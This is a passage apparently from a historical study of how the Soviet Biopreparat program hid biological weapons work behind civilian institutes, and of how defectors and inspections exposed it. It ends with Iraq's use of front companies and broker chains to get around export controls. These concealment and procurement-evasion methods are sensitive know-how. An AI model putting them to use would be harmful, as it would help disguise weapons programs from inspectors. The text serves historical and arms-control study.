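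The date of the original decision is less certain. Leitenberg puts it at the end of 1971, while Zilinskas gives 1969–1971 in one place and 1972 in another. Russia still keeps the documents secret, and the scientists who have talked about the program lacked the clearance to know what the Politburo discussed.

By then, the Soviet Union had long been hiding weapons capacity in civilian factories. In 1974 Biopreparat took over two such plants, at Berdsk in Siberia and at Omutninsk, west of the Urals, which had made civilian products while standing ready to make weapons in wartime. As a boy in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, Alibek had played in a rusting factory with large "Keep Out" signs across the street from his apartment block. Years later he learned from old reports that the Ministry of Agriculture had used it until the early 1960s to make agents against crops and livestock.

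### Who ran it

On paper, Biopreparat belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry. Glavmikrobioprom was a real civilian body that the government had set up in the early 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

*Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the Defense Ministry funded Biopreparat and that its head held the rank of lieutenant general. The ministry's 15th Directorate, which ran the army's own biological weapons institutes, also supervised Biopreparat's. Alibek adds that a high-ranking general handled the budget inside the state planning committee because the government did not trust civilian planners with it. In 1990 he was authorized to spend the equivalent of $200 million, including $70 million on new buildings.

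A secret body, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, linked the civilian and military sides. The Council of Ministers set it up in 1972 with members from the Defense Ministry, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Brezhnev and Prime Minister Aleksey Kosygin approved the members. The council's name would not have attracted attention. The 1986 editorial openly praises a similar-sounding interdepartmental council on "physico-chemical biology and biotechnology".

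Sources differ on who chaired the secret council. Bozheyeva and colleagues identify him as the well-known virologist Vladimir Zhdanov. *Return to Obolensk*, a book chapter about Domaradskij, suggests that he may have been Victor Zhdanov, who had started the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox. That reputation would have made him a very good choice to lead a council that was supposed to look civilian.

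Domaradskij, the council's deputy head, called it the "brain center" of the whole program. Alibek remembers it as an advisory board of 25 people and considers Biopreparat the program's brains. Domaradskij knew the council in its early years and Alibek in its last ones, so the council may have lost influence over time. By the late 1980s Biopreparat was working from a five-year plan of nearly 300 projects, which the Military-Industrial Commission had handed down. Biopreparat's managers called the Defense Ministry "the Customer".

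In *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, Zilinskas (2006) writes that an institute's weapons work followed the directives of the 15th Directorate, whatever civilian body the institute belonged to. The Defense Ministry paid for this work and would have received the weapons, so he is probably right about who had final authority. But the ministry had not invented the program. According to Leitenberg's 2013 lecture slides, which the University of Maryland research center CISSM published, the ministry was unenthusiastic about the new direction and partly continued with its older methods.

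Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the program. The others were in the Defense Ministry, the Ministry of Agriculture and the Ministry of Health. Estimates of their size do not fit together very well:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek and Handelman | Biopreparat's staff in the late 1980s | About 30,000 |
| Alibek and Handelman | Staff of the whole program in the late 1980s | More than 60,000 |
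| Bozheyeva and colleagues | Biopreparat's research and production sites | Some 40 |
| CISSM | Biopreparat's sites | 5 leading ones and 40 others |
| Leitenberg | Sites in all four parts of the program | 40 to 50, plus a test range on an island |

Leitenberg's total for the whole program is about the same as the other counts for Biopreparat alone, probably because they treat reserve factories, design offices and mostly civilian plants differently. Both staff figures come from Alibek. He should have known how many people worked for Biopreparat, but he had less reason to know about the army's institutes, which kept their secrets from Biopreparat too.

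Alibek is not always reliable on military matters. He describes a 1988 meeting about loading disease agents onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but according to Leitenberg's slides, no such weapon existed and Alibek had not mentioned it when American officials questioned him. His account of the offices, factories and security rules he worked with every day deserves more trust, and Bozheyeva and colleagues independently describe much of the same organization.

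### Two cover stories, one behind the other

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and a Biopreparat institute had two. Leitenberg's slides describe the system.

The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian work, which was partly true. According to the slides, about 15 percent of the work was civilian, and it served as cover by giving the institute something to tell the local population. FAS's *Biopreparat* gives a much higher figure, with the staff split about evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". The two figures may reflect different definitions, since a vaccine against a disease that the army planned to spread could count as medicine or as part of the weapons program.

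The "closed legend" was for people who could see that the institute was doing more than that. They heard that it was secretly working on defense against biological attack. Zilinskas explains that if a regional official became curious about the local institute, its managers would say the research was secret because it was defensive. The story was clever because it accounted for the guards and the dangerous germs, and because the treaty allows defensive research.

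The Soviet Union also had a real defensive program, called Problem 5. Its lead agency was the anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes that had long protected the country against plague and other dangerous diseases. Biopreparat's weapons scientists used Problem 5 as their cover, but the scientists who worked in it, except perhaps a few directors, did not know about the weapons.

The two legends hid the weapons program, code-named Ferment. Staff needed an "F clearance" to be officially told its purpose. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, 30 of 4,200 people had one.

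The other 4,170 may still have had some idea. Zilinskas thinks that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians didn't know what their work was ultimately for, but Domaradskij said that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand it. A technician who saw one step of one project may well have believed the work was for a vaccine. A senior microbiologist is less likely to have believed that, and may have preferred not to ask.

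Biopreparat's names and addresses revealed little about its work. Institutes had post office box numbers instead of addresses. The 15th Directorate was Post Office Box A-1968, and Omutninsk was B-8389 in coded cables. Even in Politburo and Central Committee papers, biological weapons were called "Special Problems". Biopreparat's headquarters occupied the former home of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff, a yellow brick mansion on a small side street in Moscow.

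Alibek, an army colonel, never wore his uniform there. He had two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen carried. One showed his military rank, and the other identified him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat.

The Omutninsk facility made pesticides and other farm chemicals, as it officially claimed. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there, in a forest outside the town. A concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded the working area. But trucks came and went all day, children went to school on the grounds, and the guards at the front gate wore no uniforms. Alibek thought a visitor could have mistaken it for any of the self-contained factory towns the Soviet Union had built in remote places. The pesticide workers did not know why so many young university graduates kept arriving for training.

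Biopreparat could also buy laboratory equipment abroad. When Alibek moved to Berdsk in 1976, he found hundreds of boxes of it, mostly from the United States and Britain, that had sat unopened for months. Headquarters had ordered a research laboratory for the plant, but the staff knew only how to run a production line.

### How a recruit found out

Alibek's recruitment shows how Biopreparat kept people from learning its purpose until it was hard for them to leave. In April 1975 a recruiter interviewed students who had specialized in infectious diseases at the medical institute in Tomsk, where Alibek was training as a military doctor. He told Alibek that he worked for an organization attached to the Council of Ministers and that the job had "something to do with biological defense". The conversation lasted less than ten minutes, and the recruiter warned Alibek not to mention it even to his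 parents.

Alibek suspected that this was not the whole truth, but he was flattered. At graduation, an officer announced that Alibek was assigned to the Council of Ministers, and Alibek assumed he was going to Moscow. But his letter of assignment gave only a post office box, which turned out to be in Omutninsk. On his first night there, his new commander told him off for arriving in uniform.

He signed a pledge never to reveal what he heard or did. The KGB then gave him forms describing the work as defensive and called him in for a private talk, which took five minutes. An officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but that the Americans were lying. He writes that nobody in authority ever raised an ethical question with him again.

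Other Biopreparat scientists have claimed that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the two articles that set out its main prohibitions. The KGB may have been more open with officers like Alibek than with civilians. Some scientists may also remember knowing less than they did.

After about four months, Alibek tried to leave the program. He took a five-hour train ride to Kirov to post a letter that he hoped the KGB would not open. In it he asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to ask the defense minister to transfer him. The minister wrote back warmly but refused. Alibek's father was thrilled to get the minister's letter, and Alibek soon began to feel proud of being indispensable. None of the young officers in his group left the program.

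### Stepnogorsk and the Progress plant

The best-documented Biopreparat factory was 14 kilometers from Stepnogorsk, a closed industrial town with uranium mines in northern Kazakhstan. The Soviet army had been making anthrax weapons at Sverdlovsk, but it needed another site after an accidental release there killed some 70 people in 1979. Construction of the new factory began in 1982. Bozheyeva and colleagues write that it stood in the "backyard" of Progress, a civilian plant that made pesticides and fertilizer.

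Progress supplied the base with electricity and heat and lent it construction workers and biotechnologists. Its former deputy director, Eduard Perov, ran the base during construction. In return, the base gave Progress a better process for making ethanol, and it also worked on vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines. Sharing a power supply was convenient, and it probably made the base harder to pick out, since without its own power station it could pass for a new wing of the factory.

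Alibek took over at the end of 1983. Officially he was deputy director of Progress, but his secret title, "war commander" of the entire installation, put him above the director. The weapons base had more than half the buildings in the compound, but several thousand pesticide workers were not supposed to know what it did.

Stepnogorsk was mainly a "mobilization" plant, one of several factories that the government held in reserve to make biological weapons in a war or crisis. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six in Biopreparat, while Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight in the whole program. He says that together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year. If Moscow sent a coded message, Alibek was to switch the compound to making weapons and continue until Moscow told him to stop or an enemy destroyed the plant.

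*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a factory that was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. Western experts estimated that it could have made 300 tons in ten months. Moscow never gave the order, and the factory never ran at full capacity.

A reserve factory helps a government hide a weapons program because it leaves much less to find in peacetime. Stepnogorsk was designed as a weapons plant. It had rooms for filling bomblets, and its scientists spent the 1980s developing and testing an anthrax weapon there. Keeping a factory in reserve resembles hedging, but the Soviet Union had decided long before to have biological weapons and already held stocks of them elsewhere.

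Secrecy made the base hard to staff. Alibek needed hundreds of new people, and security checks could take months, so he brought in almost two hundred workers, many without the proper clearances. The KGB officer at the base, Anatoly Bulgak, reported him. Alibek had to fly to Moscow, write out what he had done wrong and sign an official reprimand. The base still grew quickly, from 350 employees in 1984 to about 800 in 1991 according to Bozheyeva and colleagues, though Alibek remembers more than 900 by 1986.

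Several things about the compound did not fit a plant for pesticides and medicines:

- **Bunkers.** The base had underground storage and filling rooms with reinforced-concrete walls two meters thick, supposedly strong enough to survive a nuclear attack. Soil and grass covered them, so that they looked like small hills. A railway spur with loading equipment served the storage bunkers, and there was a helicopter landing site nearby.
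- **The perimeter.** High gray walls and an electric fence surrounded the compound, with motion sensors throughout. Workers had stripped the land around it of all vegetation, partly to give the guards a clear view and partly because contaminated bushes had spread infection at Sverdlovsk.
- **Two entrances.** Civilian and military employees came in separately, past armed guards at both gates.
- **The staff.** Some of the specialists held military rank, and many had come from army institutes in Sverdlovsk and Kirov. Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian administration, had no obvious need for them.
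- **Laboratories for dangerous germs.** Several buildings had filtered air and doors like a submarine's. Vaccine research could explain these, but one building also contained a large steel chamber for testing munitions, and no civilian product could explain that.
- **Unused capacity.** The main production building was six stories high and was part of a complex built for an output that it never came near. The Soviet economy had plenty of idle factories, but few of them were new and could get almost any equipment they asked for.

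In 1997, when Kazakhstan was trying to turn the base into a drug company, American specialists also noticed that its buildings did not meet international standards for making pharmaceuticals and would have needed heavy investment. This is weak evidence that the base's civilian purpose was a cover, because many ordinary Soviet drug factories might have failed the same test.

An outsider could have seen the fence, the railway spur and the grassy mounds of the bunkers, but not the test chamber or the officers' second passports. Walls and armed guards were also common at other Soviet industrial sites, especially near uranium mines. The bunkers were the best visible clue, since a pesticide maker has little reason to protect its stock against a nuclear attack, but they might have suggested another military use, such as storing ammunition.

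The KGB had a unit at the base for hiding clues like these, the Division for Special Countermeasures Against Foreign Engineering Intelligence Services. The base produced more waste as it grew, and Bulgak hired a civilian engineer named Markin to disguise it. Markin did the job well, but after his marriage went bad he wrote from his mother's village in the Gorky region to ask if he could retire there, insisting that he was not a traitor. Alibek saw no harm in it, but Bulgak said Markin knew too much. Some weeks later Bulgak reported cheerfully that Markin had drowned while swimming drunk. Alibek asked whether someone had killed him, and Bulgak replied, "How would I know?" Alibek clearly suspected murder, but he had no evidence beyond Bulgak's manner.

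In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to convert part of the base to making civilian products such as insulin and to mothball the rest, but the Soviet Union broke up before they could do so. Newly independent Kazakhstan inherited the base and three other sites from the biological weapons program. Moscow had run all four directly, and local officials had little idea what had gone on there.

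## How Biopreparat was exposed

Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had little idea that Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organization, was doing much of the weapons work. They learned this when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

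### What the West knew before 1989

For most of the Cold War, American intelligence had very little evidence of Soviet biological weapons work. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, describes two declassified estimates. The 1954 estimate shows no knowledge of any specific program. In 1963 analysts believed that the Soviet Union was doing active research, but they had found no factory for making germs in bulk and no sign of a stockpile. They added that existing vaccine plants could supply the germs. This came close to describing what Biopreparat later did, but it was true of any country with a vaccine industry, so it did not help analysts decide where to look.

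The first strong clue was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet physicians put the deaths at 64. The National Security Archive points out that a military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighborhood. The Soviet government said the victims had caught the disease from illegally sold meat from animals that had eaten contaminated feed. This cover story was plausible because livestock get anthrax and people do catch it from meat. The United States did not believe it and, from March 1980, regularly asked for a better explanation.

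Some Western scientists believed it for a time. In 1988 three of the physicians Moscow had sent to deal with the outbreak toured the United States and gave more details. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, found their account plausible. In a June 1991 article published by UNIDIR (1991), the UN's disarmament research institute, he still described the dispute between the two explanations as unsettled. He also complained that the Soviet Union had not let outsiders visit Sverdlovsk to meet survivors and local doctors.

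Meselson had good reason to distrust American accusations. The United States had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Laboratories in several countries could not confirm the first reports of toxins. The yellow spots were full of pollen, and none of the samples proved to be anything but bee droppings. The American government never withdrew the charge, so a scientist who had followed the affair could fairly wonder whether the government was wrong about Sverdlovsk too.

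The US government was right that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a military compound. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson led a team to the city to work out where the victims had been during the day. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the compound, and that animals had died farther out along the same line. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat, but that would have made people ill wherever they bought it. By the time the study appeared, Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

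Proof of the leak in 1979 would still not have exposed Biopreparat, because the compound belonged to the army.

Arkady Shevchenko, a defector who had advised the Soviet foreign minister, had also said publicly that the weapons work was continuing. In his 1985 memoir, he recalled the military's advice to go ahead and sign the convention: "without international controls, who would know anyway?" But as a diplomat, he could describe an attitude in Moscow but not say which sites to inspect.

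The Soviet government itself published the addresses of some Biopreparat institutes. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year about certain high-security laboratories. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, report that the Soviet Union declared four military centers with the second-highest level of containment and eight non-military centers with the highest. It also voluntarily listed the military unit at Sverdlovsk, which it said had no containment laboratories. According to Leitenberg, the 1989 declaration helped reveal a second, nominally civilian network, including Biopreparat's institutes at Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. But declaring a high-containment laboratory showed very little about its purpose, because any country that studies deadly viruses needs one.

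By the late 1980s, the suspicion was well established. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of violations in its annual compliance reports since 1984, and leaks to the press had named several sites. But many officials were still unconvinced. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, recalls in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that there were "considerable worries" but that "a lot of cold water was poured on this."

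### Vladimir Pasechnik

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. His Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research. Accounts differ on where he defected. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), which includes Pasechnik's first interview, says he defected on a business trip to Britain. Others say he walked into the British embassy in Paris and flew to England a few hours later, after intelligence officers had confirmed who he was.

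He had been the founding director of Biopreparat's institute for "ultrapure" preparations in Leningrad, where about 400 people worked. Biopreparat offered him the post in 1975, when he was 38, and he spent about five years fighting for staff, equipment and buildings. His institute studied how to make germs from the other institutes more effective as weapons, so he also knew something about their work.

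Pasechnik told the British what the main institutes did. Obolensk, outside Moscow, grew plague and anthrax bacteria, and Koltsovo in Siberia worked on deadly viruses. His own institute used harmless vaccine strains because it was in the middle of Leningrad. His staff built an explosive chamber and aerosol test rooms to find out what concentration of airborne germs would do the most harm. They worked on tularemia, a debilitating fever, from 1983 to 1985. Biopreparat's council then ordered "very intensive work" on plague. One aim was a strain resistant to Western antibiotics, though Pasechnik said nobody had made one by the time he left.

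He doubted that plague shells would be much use in battle, because the fighting might be over before anyone fell ill. He thought plague bombs used against a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them. He also reported discussions about having special forces or terrorists release the disease in an undeclared war, since the attacker could pass the outbreak off as natural.

The British had reason to be careful with Pasechnik's account. He was a single source, he described a program far larger than most officials had imagined, and he had spent fourteen years helping to hide it. The yellow rain charge had also relied on witnesses, and American investigators in Thailand later came to doubt many of them. British officers questioned Pasechnik over several years and could compare his account with satellite pictures and with reports that both countries had been collecting since the 1970s,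 which had seemed inconclusive until then.

His account persuaded President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev denied that an offensive program existed, and when they kept asking, he promised to look into it. In 1990 he agreed to let a joint team visit Biopreparat.

### The visits of January 1991

The two sides then spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the boundaries of the sites, vaccinations and what the visitors could record. The talks gave Biopreparat time to prepare. According to Russian press accounts that Leitenberg cites, after Pasechnik defected, its managers shipped special equipment out of the idle production shops at its reserve factories, destroyed some of it and stored the rest elsewhere. They allegedly destroyed documents too.

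The team had no more than fifteen members, including interpreters. It went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well:

| Institute | What the visitors met with | What the hosts said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Immunology, Chekhov | A biological research institute that Pasechnik had identified as part of the program | No candid account of its work |
| Microbiology, Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers, an explosive chamber and plague laboratories | Kept the visitors out of some areas, citing quarantine, and argued over access to the explosive chamber |
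| Molecular biology (Vector), Koltsovo | Smallpox research, and a chamber that could spread related viruses with explosives | Technical staff admitted to the smallpox work, then senior officials contradicted them |
| Ultrapure preparations, Leningrad | Aerosol and explosive chambers, enclosed milling machines and work on producing plague | Said the chambers were for agriculture and the mills for grinding salt |

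The chambers were the most telling of these finds. A vaccine developer may need to expose animals to airborne germs, but has no obvious reason to have a room for setting off explosives among them. Smallpox was also hard to explain at an institute that had not admitted to having it. Yet the visitors found no weapon, filled shell or written order. They could not examine documents and had to argue over every sample.

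Visitors who had read Pasechnik's account could match the chambers to what he had said about them and come away nearly certain. Other visitors would have seen suspicious equipment and heard poor excuses.

### The return visit and Ken Alibek

The Soviet side had insisted on seeing American sites in exchange. In December 1991 a delegation that included Alibek toured four of them: the Dugway test range in Utah, the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a firm in Pennsylvania that made vaccines for the military. The United States had run a biological weapons program until 1969, and the delegation saw plenty of its remains. Pine Bluff had decaying storage bunkers, fermenters and filling lines, and Dugway still had usable test grids.

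The Soviet delegation concluded that the Americans had mothballed their program and could restart it. This was convenient because the Americans suspected the same of the Soviet reserve factories. But the comparison was poor, because nobody could have made a weapon quickly on the derelict production lines at Pine Bluff, while Biopreparat had built the Stepnogorsk base in the 1980s and kept it ready for use.

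Alibek resigned from Biopreparat in 1992 and fled to the United States with his family. Alibek and Handelman write that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. Unlike Pasechnik, who had run one institute, Alibek had helped run the whole organization. He had also been among the hosts of the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that Biopreparat had deceived the visitors before and during the visits.

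The two defectors' accounts of the institutes they both knew broadly agree. The disputes over Alibek's claims mostly concern the armed forces, including the doubtful SS-18 story and whether the military had stockpiles. Alibek said in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview under his original name, that the Ministry of Defense stored biological weapons at its own facilities. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical troops, said in September 1992 that there had never been any stockpiles because such weapons deteriorate in storage.

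The American government agreed with Alibek. Its January 1993 report listed stockpiling among the Soviet violations, but the report came out after he arrived and may have relied on him. Kuntsevich had an obvious interest in denying the stockpiling. Western inspectors never got into the military sites, so nobody outside Russia has been able to check.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

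The first official Russian admission came in January 1992, when Yeltsin, shortly before a trip to see President Bush, spoke only of "a lag in implementing" the Biological Weapons Convention. On 11 April he issued a decree banning all work that violated it. He did so partly to secure American aid for dismantling Soviet weapons, which the Senate had made conditional on Russia's commitment to its arms control treaties.

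Yeltsin put Kuntsevich in charge of carrying out the decree. The Ministry of Defense renamed its biological weapons directorate but kept the staff, and gave the top job to the general who had run the program since 1985. Even after Yeltsin's admission, the General Staff's experts maintained that the accusations were lies and that all such work had stopped in 1975.

The Foreign Ministry seemed unable to find out what was going on. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?" Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov told Urban. Urban then went to Pasechnik's old institute in December 1992, where the new director said it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Urban replied that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the institute's role, but the director and his colleagues still would not admit it. One scientist there whispered to Urban not to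 believe the director.

In August 1992 the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart. They said parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work on a plague strain resistant to sixteen antibiotics. Three years earlier, Pasechnik had described such a strain as unfinished, so the two governments evidently had newer sources.

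The three countries met in Moscow that September and issued a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site and cut the staff of its military biological programs by half. It also said it had cut research funding by 30 percent, which, as Leitenberg points out, was much less than the complete halt Yeltsin had promised in February. Russia agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, and the three would then work out terms for visits to military ones.

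The process began with a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute in November 1992. Oddly, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The investigators found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

Between October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited the reserve factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk and a veterinary institute at Pokrov, and returned to Obolensk. At the first three sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for filling weapons. American officials described a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose".

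The rules helped the hosts because each round covered only four sites and Russia defined a site by its legal ownership. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspicious organizations shared the grounds, and the visitors could enter those only by giving up a visit somewhere else. Hansard (1999), the record of Britain's Parliament, shows that five years later a minister still refused to name the four sites, partly to protect commercial confidences.

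Russia also had the right to make return visits, and it chose American drug plants. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. At Pfizer's plant in Vigo, Indiana, the Russians found equipment that the American government had installed during the Second World War to make anthrax. In April 1994 Radio Moscow announced that Pfizer was "producing biological weapons". Evans Medical, a British company, had an easier time and showed its visitors that it had only packaged anthrax vaccine.

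Vaynman and Volpe's point about inspections that reveal too much fits this episode well. The visits probably revealed none of Pfizer's secrets, but they alarmed the American drug industry, and the industry's opposition contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection agreement for the convention.

The process stalled over the military laboratories. In 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own old weapons programs at a meeting in London. Russia's account that autumn fell far short of what they had expected. In May 1995 Yeltsin's government agreed in principle to allow visits to military sites that August, but the visits never took place. The Russian foreign minister wrote to Washington about the matter in April 1996 and got no answer.

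Russia was mainly responsible for the laboratories staying closed, since it could have opened them at any time. But by then the United States and Britain wanted Yeltsin's cooperation on other matters, and they stopped pressing the issue. The insistence on reciprocity had also turned an investigation of one country's violations into an exchange of complaints.

### What the insiders knew

Satellites could show that a site had fences, bunkers and new buildings, and visitors could describe the equipment inside, but Pasechnik and Alibek could explain what it was all for. When a host said that a chamber was for farm research, Pasechnik could say who had ordered it and which germs his staff had tested there. He also told the visitors which sites to choose. He knew all four sites they visited in 1991, and without him the two governments might have used their only chance on less important ones.

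Neither man knew how the program had started or what the generals planned to do with the weapons. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know this, and according to Zilinskas its scientists learned what they could from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. Pasechnik said that nobody told him directly why his institute existed, and that he worked out its aims from top-secret documents that Biopreparat sent him. Some of his former colleagues said they had not known about the treaty, and Pasechnik said he learned of it only after he defected.

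It is also unclear how much Gorbachev knew. Urban thinks Gorbachev must have demanded and received an explanation after so many Western complaints. Officials who talked to Leitenberg believed that the military stonewalled Gorbachev. He may have asked and received a false answer, or he may have known enough not to press hard for one.

In his interviews, Leitenberg found no good explanation for why the generals kept the program while giving up thousands of missiles and tanks, and the people who could say more have not talked. Habit and secrecy were part of the reason, and Soviet intelligence apparently never believed that the Americans had really ended their own program.

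Insider information also goes out of date. Two more sources from inside the program reached the West in the winter of 1992 and the autumn of 1993, and said that work was continuing despite Yeltsin's ban. No one of Pasechnik's or Alibek's rank has publicly described Russia's military laboratories since then.

### Russia's position today

According to Zilinskas, high-level Russian officials have said since Vladimir Putin became president that the Soviet program was purely defensive and broke no law. Biopreparat's managers once told curious local officials the same cover story, known as the "closed legend."

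Russia now makes accusations of its own. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the general who commands Russia's chemical and biological defense troops cited newly released American documents as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention. The documents included a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. But a list of germs is weak evidence by itself, since public health laboratories study the same ones. A case comparable to the one against Biopreparat would need something like the explosive chambers at Leningrad, or an insider's account of the laboratories' purpose.

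The State Department (2025) stated in its April compliance report that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". It judged that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and could now produce and use biological weapons. This is much stronger than the "concerns" that American officials expressed in the mid-1990s. The main recent evidence it made public is an expensive renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists made weapons from viruses. The renovation shows that Russia values the institute, but not what the scientists do there. The department may have better evidence that it keeps secret.

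The report's charge that Russia's annual declarations have never revealed any military site also seems too broad. Leitenberg records that the Soviet Union declared five military laboratories in 1987, including the one at Sergiyev Posad, and that Russia apparently listed them again in 1993. The department may have meant only that Russia has never declared the laboratories' part in the weapons program, which would be a fair complaint.

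The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024. In October 2026 the United States officially asked Russia for more information about a reported plague scare, according to *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026). Plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia, so the report alone is not evidence of a weapon.

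## Front companies and false factories in Iraq, Libya and South Africa

In the 1980s Iraq, Libya and South Africa each ran a secret weapons program, much smaller than Biopreparat, and hid it behind companies. Iraq passed off a germ factory as an animal-feed plant. Libya said its poison gas factory made medicines. South Africa's military set up laboratories that looked like private businesses.

### What a front company does

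A front company lets an army do business with people who might turn it away. Under an innocent name, the company can order equipment, hire scientists, own laboratories and open bank accounts, and its suppliers and staff need never meet anyone from the military. Iran later used one, Kalaye Electric, for nuclear work.

*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a report by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over the inspection of Iraq in 1999, describes how front companies buy abroad. In the 1970s Iraq had little need to hide its purchases, because there were no international controls on exports of dual-use chemical and biological equipment. Its weapons establishments opened bank accounts, signed contracts and left the shipping to the supplier. In 1984 UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War, and governments began to require export licenses.

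Iraq responded by putting more companies between its weapons makers and the manufacturers. A purchase could go through four stages:

1. An Iraqi body with a plausible civilian need placed the order. The state oil refining organization bought for the chemical weapons program. The Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID) bought for the research center that ran the biological one. Some laboratory equipment came through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health.
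2. A broker with an office in a third country took over. Exporters ask for an end-user certificate, a document that names the final user of the goods, and the broker could supply one that named a company outside Iraq.
3. A foreign trading company bought the goods, so the manufacturer never dealt with an Iraqi.
4. Freight companies moved the shipment through several ports to one of Iraq's neighbors, and an Iraqi shipper carried it over the border.

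Payments went through their own chain, with new bank accounts at each stage. Iraq used about 80 branches of foreign banks for its weapons purchases between the mid-1970s and 1990. Iraqi intelligence officers abroad sometimes paid cash to brokers who accepted it, which left fewer records. Using these methods, Iraq bought more than 1,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons.

Unlike the oil refining organization, which did serve the oil industry, other fronts existed mainly to buy for the military. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, described a trading company called Al-Basha'ir, which Iraq's military industry founded in 1991. Its name was on hundreds of contracts for weapons and dual-use goods, but it also traded in food, building materials and generators as cover.

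More than 200 foreign suppliers contributed to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs before 1990. Some knew what they were helping to make, but many did not. The suppliers, banks and shippers kept records in other countries, where Iraq could not destroy them. UN inspectors later traced purchases through supplier governments, account codes and the markings on crates. They also interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods.

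### Al Hakam and the missing growth medium

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for checking the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA was responsible for checking the nuclear program.

In March 1988, Iraq chose a site called Al Hakam for a germ weapons plant. It later told UNSCOM that the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed produced from microbes. This was a good cover story because producing the feed also requires fermenters. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), the biological program had trouble importing fermenters in the late 1980s and took most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had bought it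 for legitimate work, including veterinary laboratories.

By April 1995, UNSCOM had found many discrepancies at Al Hakam, which it listed in a report (United Nations, 1995). The building Iraq had declared as an animal house had expensive filters on the air going in and out. Iraqi officials said the filters were there to stop animal diseases, but a building used only to feed animals would not need them. A supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, officials said they had lost that page.

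Iraq also claimed that Al Hakam was meant to be one of the world's largest plants of its kind, yet it could not produce any public announcement of the plant. No foreign contractor had ever visited. Iraqi buyers had falsified the end-user certificate for one fermenter, naming a different site and organization.

The secrecy alone proved little, because Iraq was a secretive country that had just fought an eight-year war. The growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria, was much harder to explain. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections, but in 1988 TSMID, the import division, bought nearly 39 metric tons. Iraq said it had bought the medium for the Health Ministry's hospital laboratories and had ordered too much by mistake.

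By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year. At that rate, 39 tons would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

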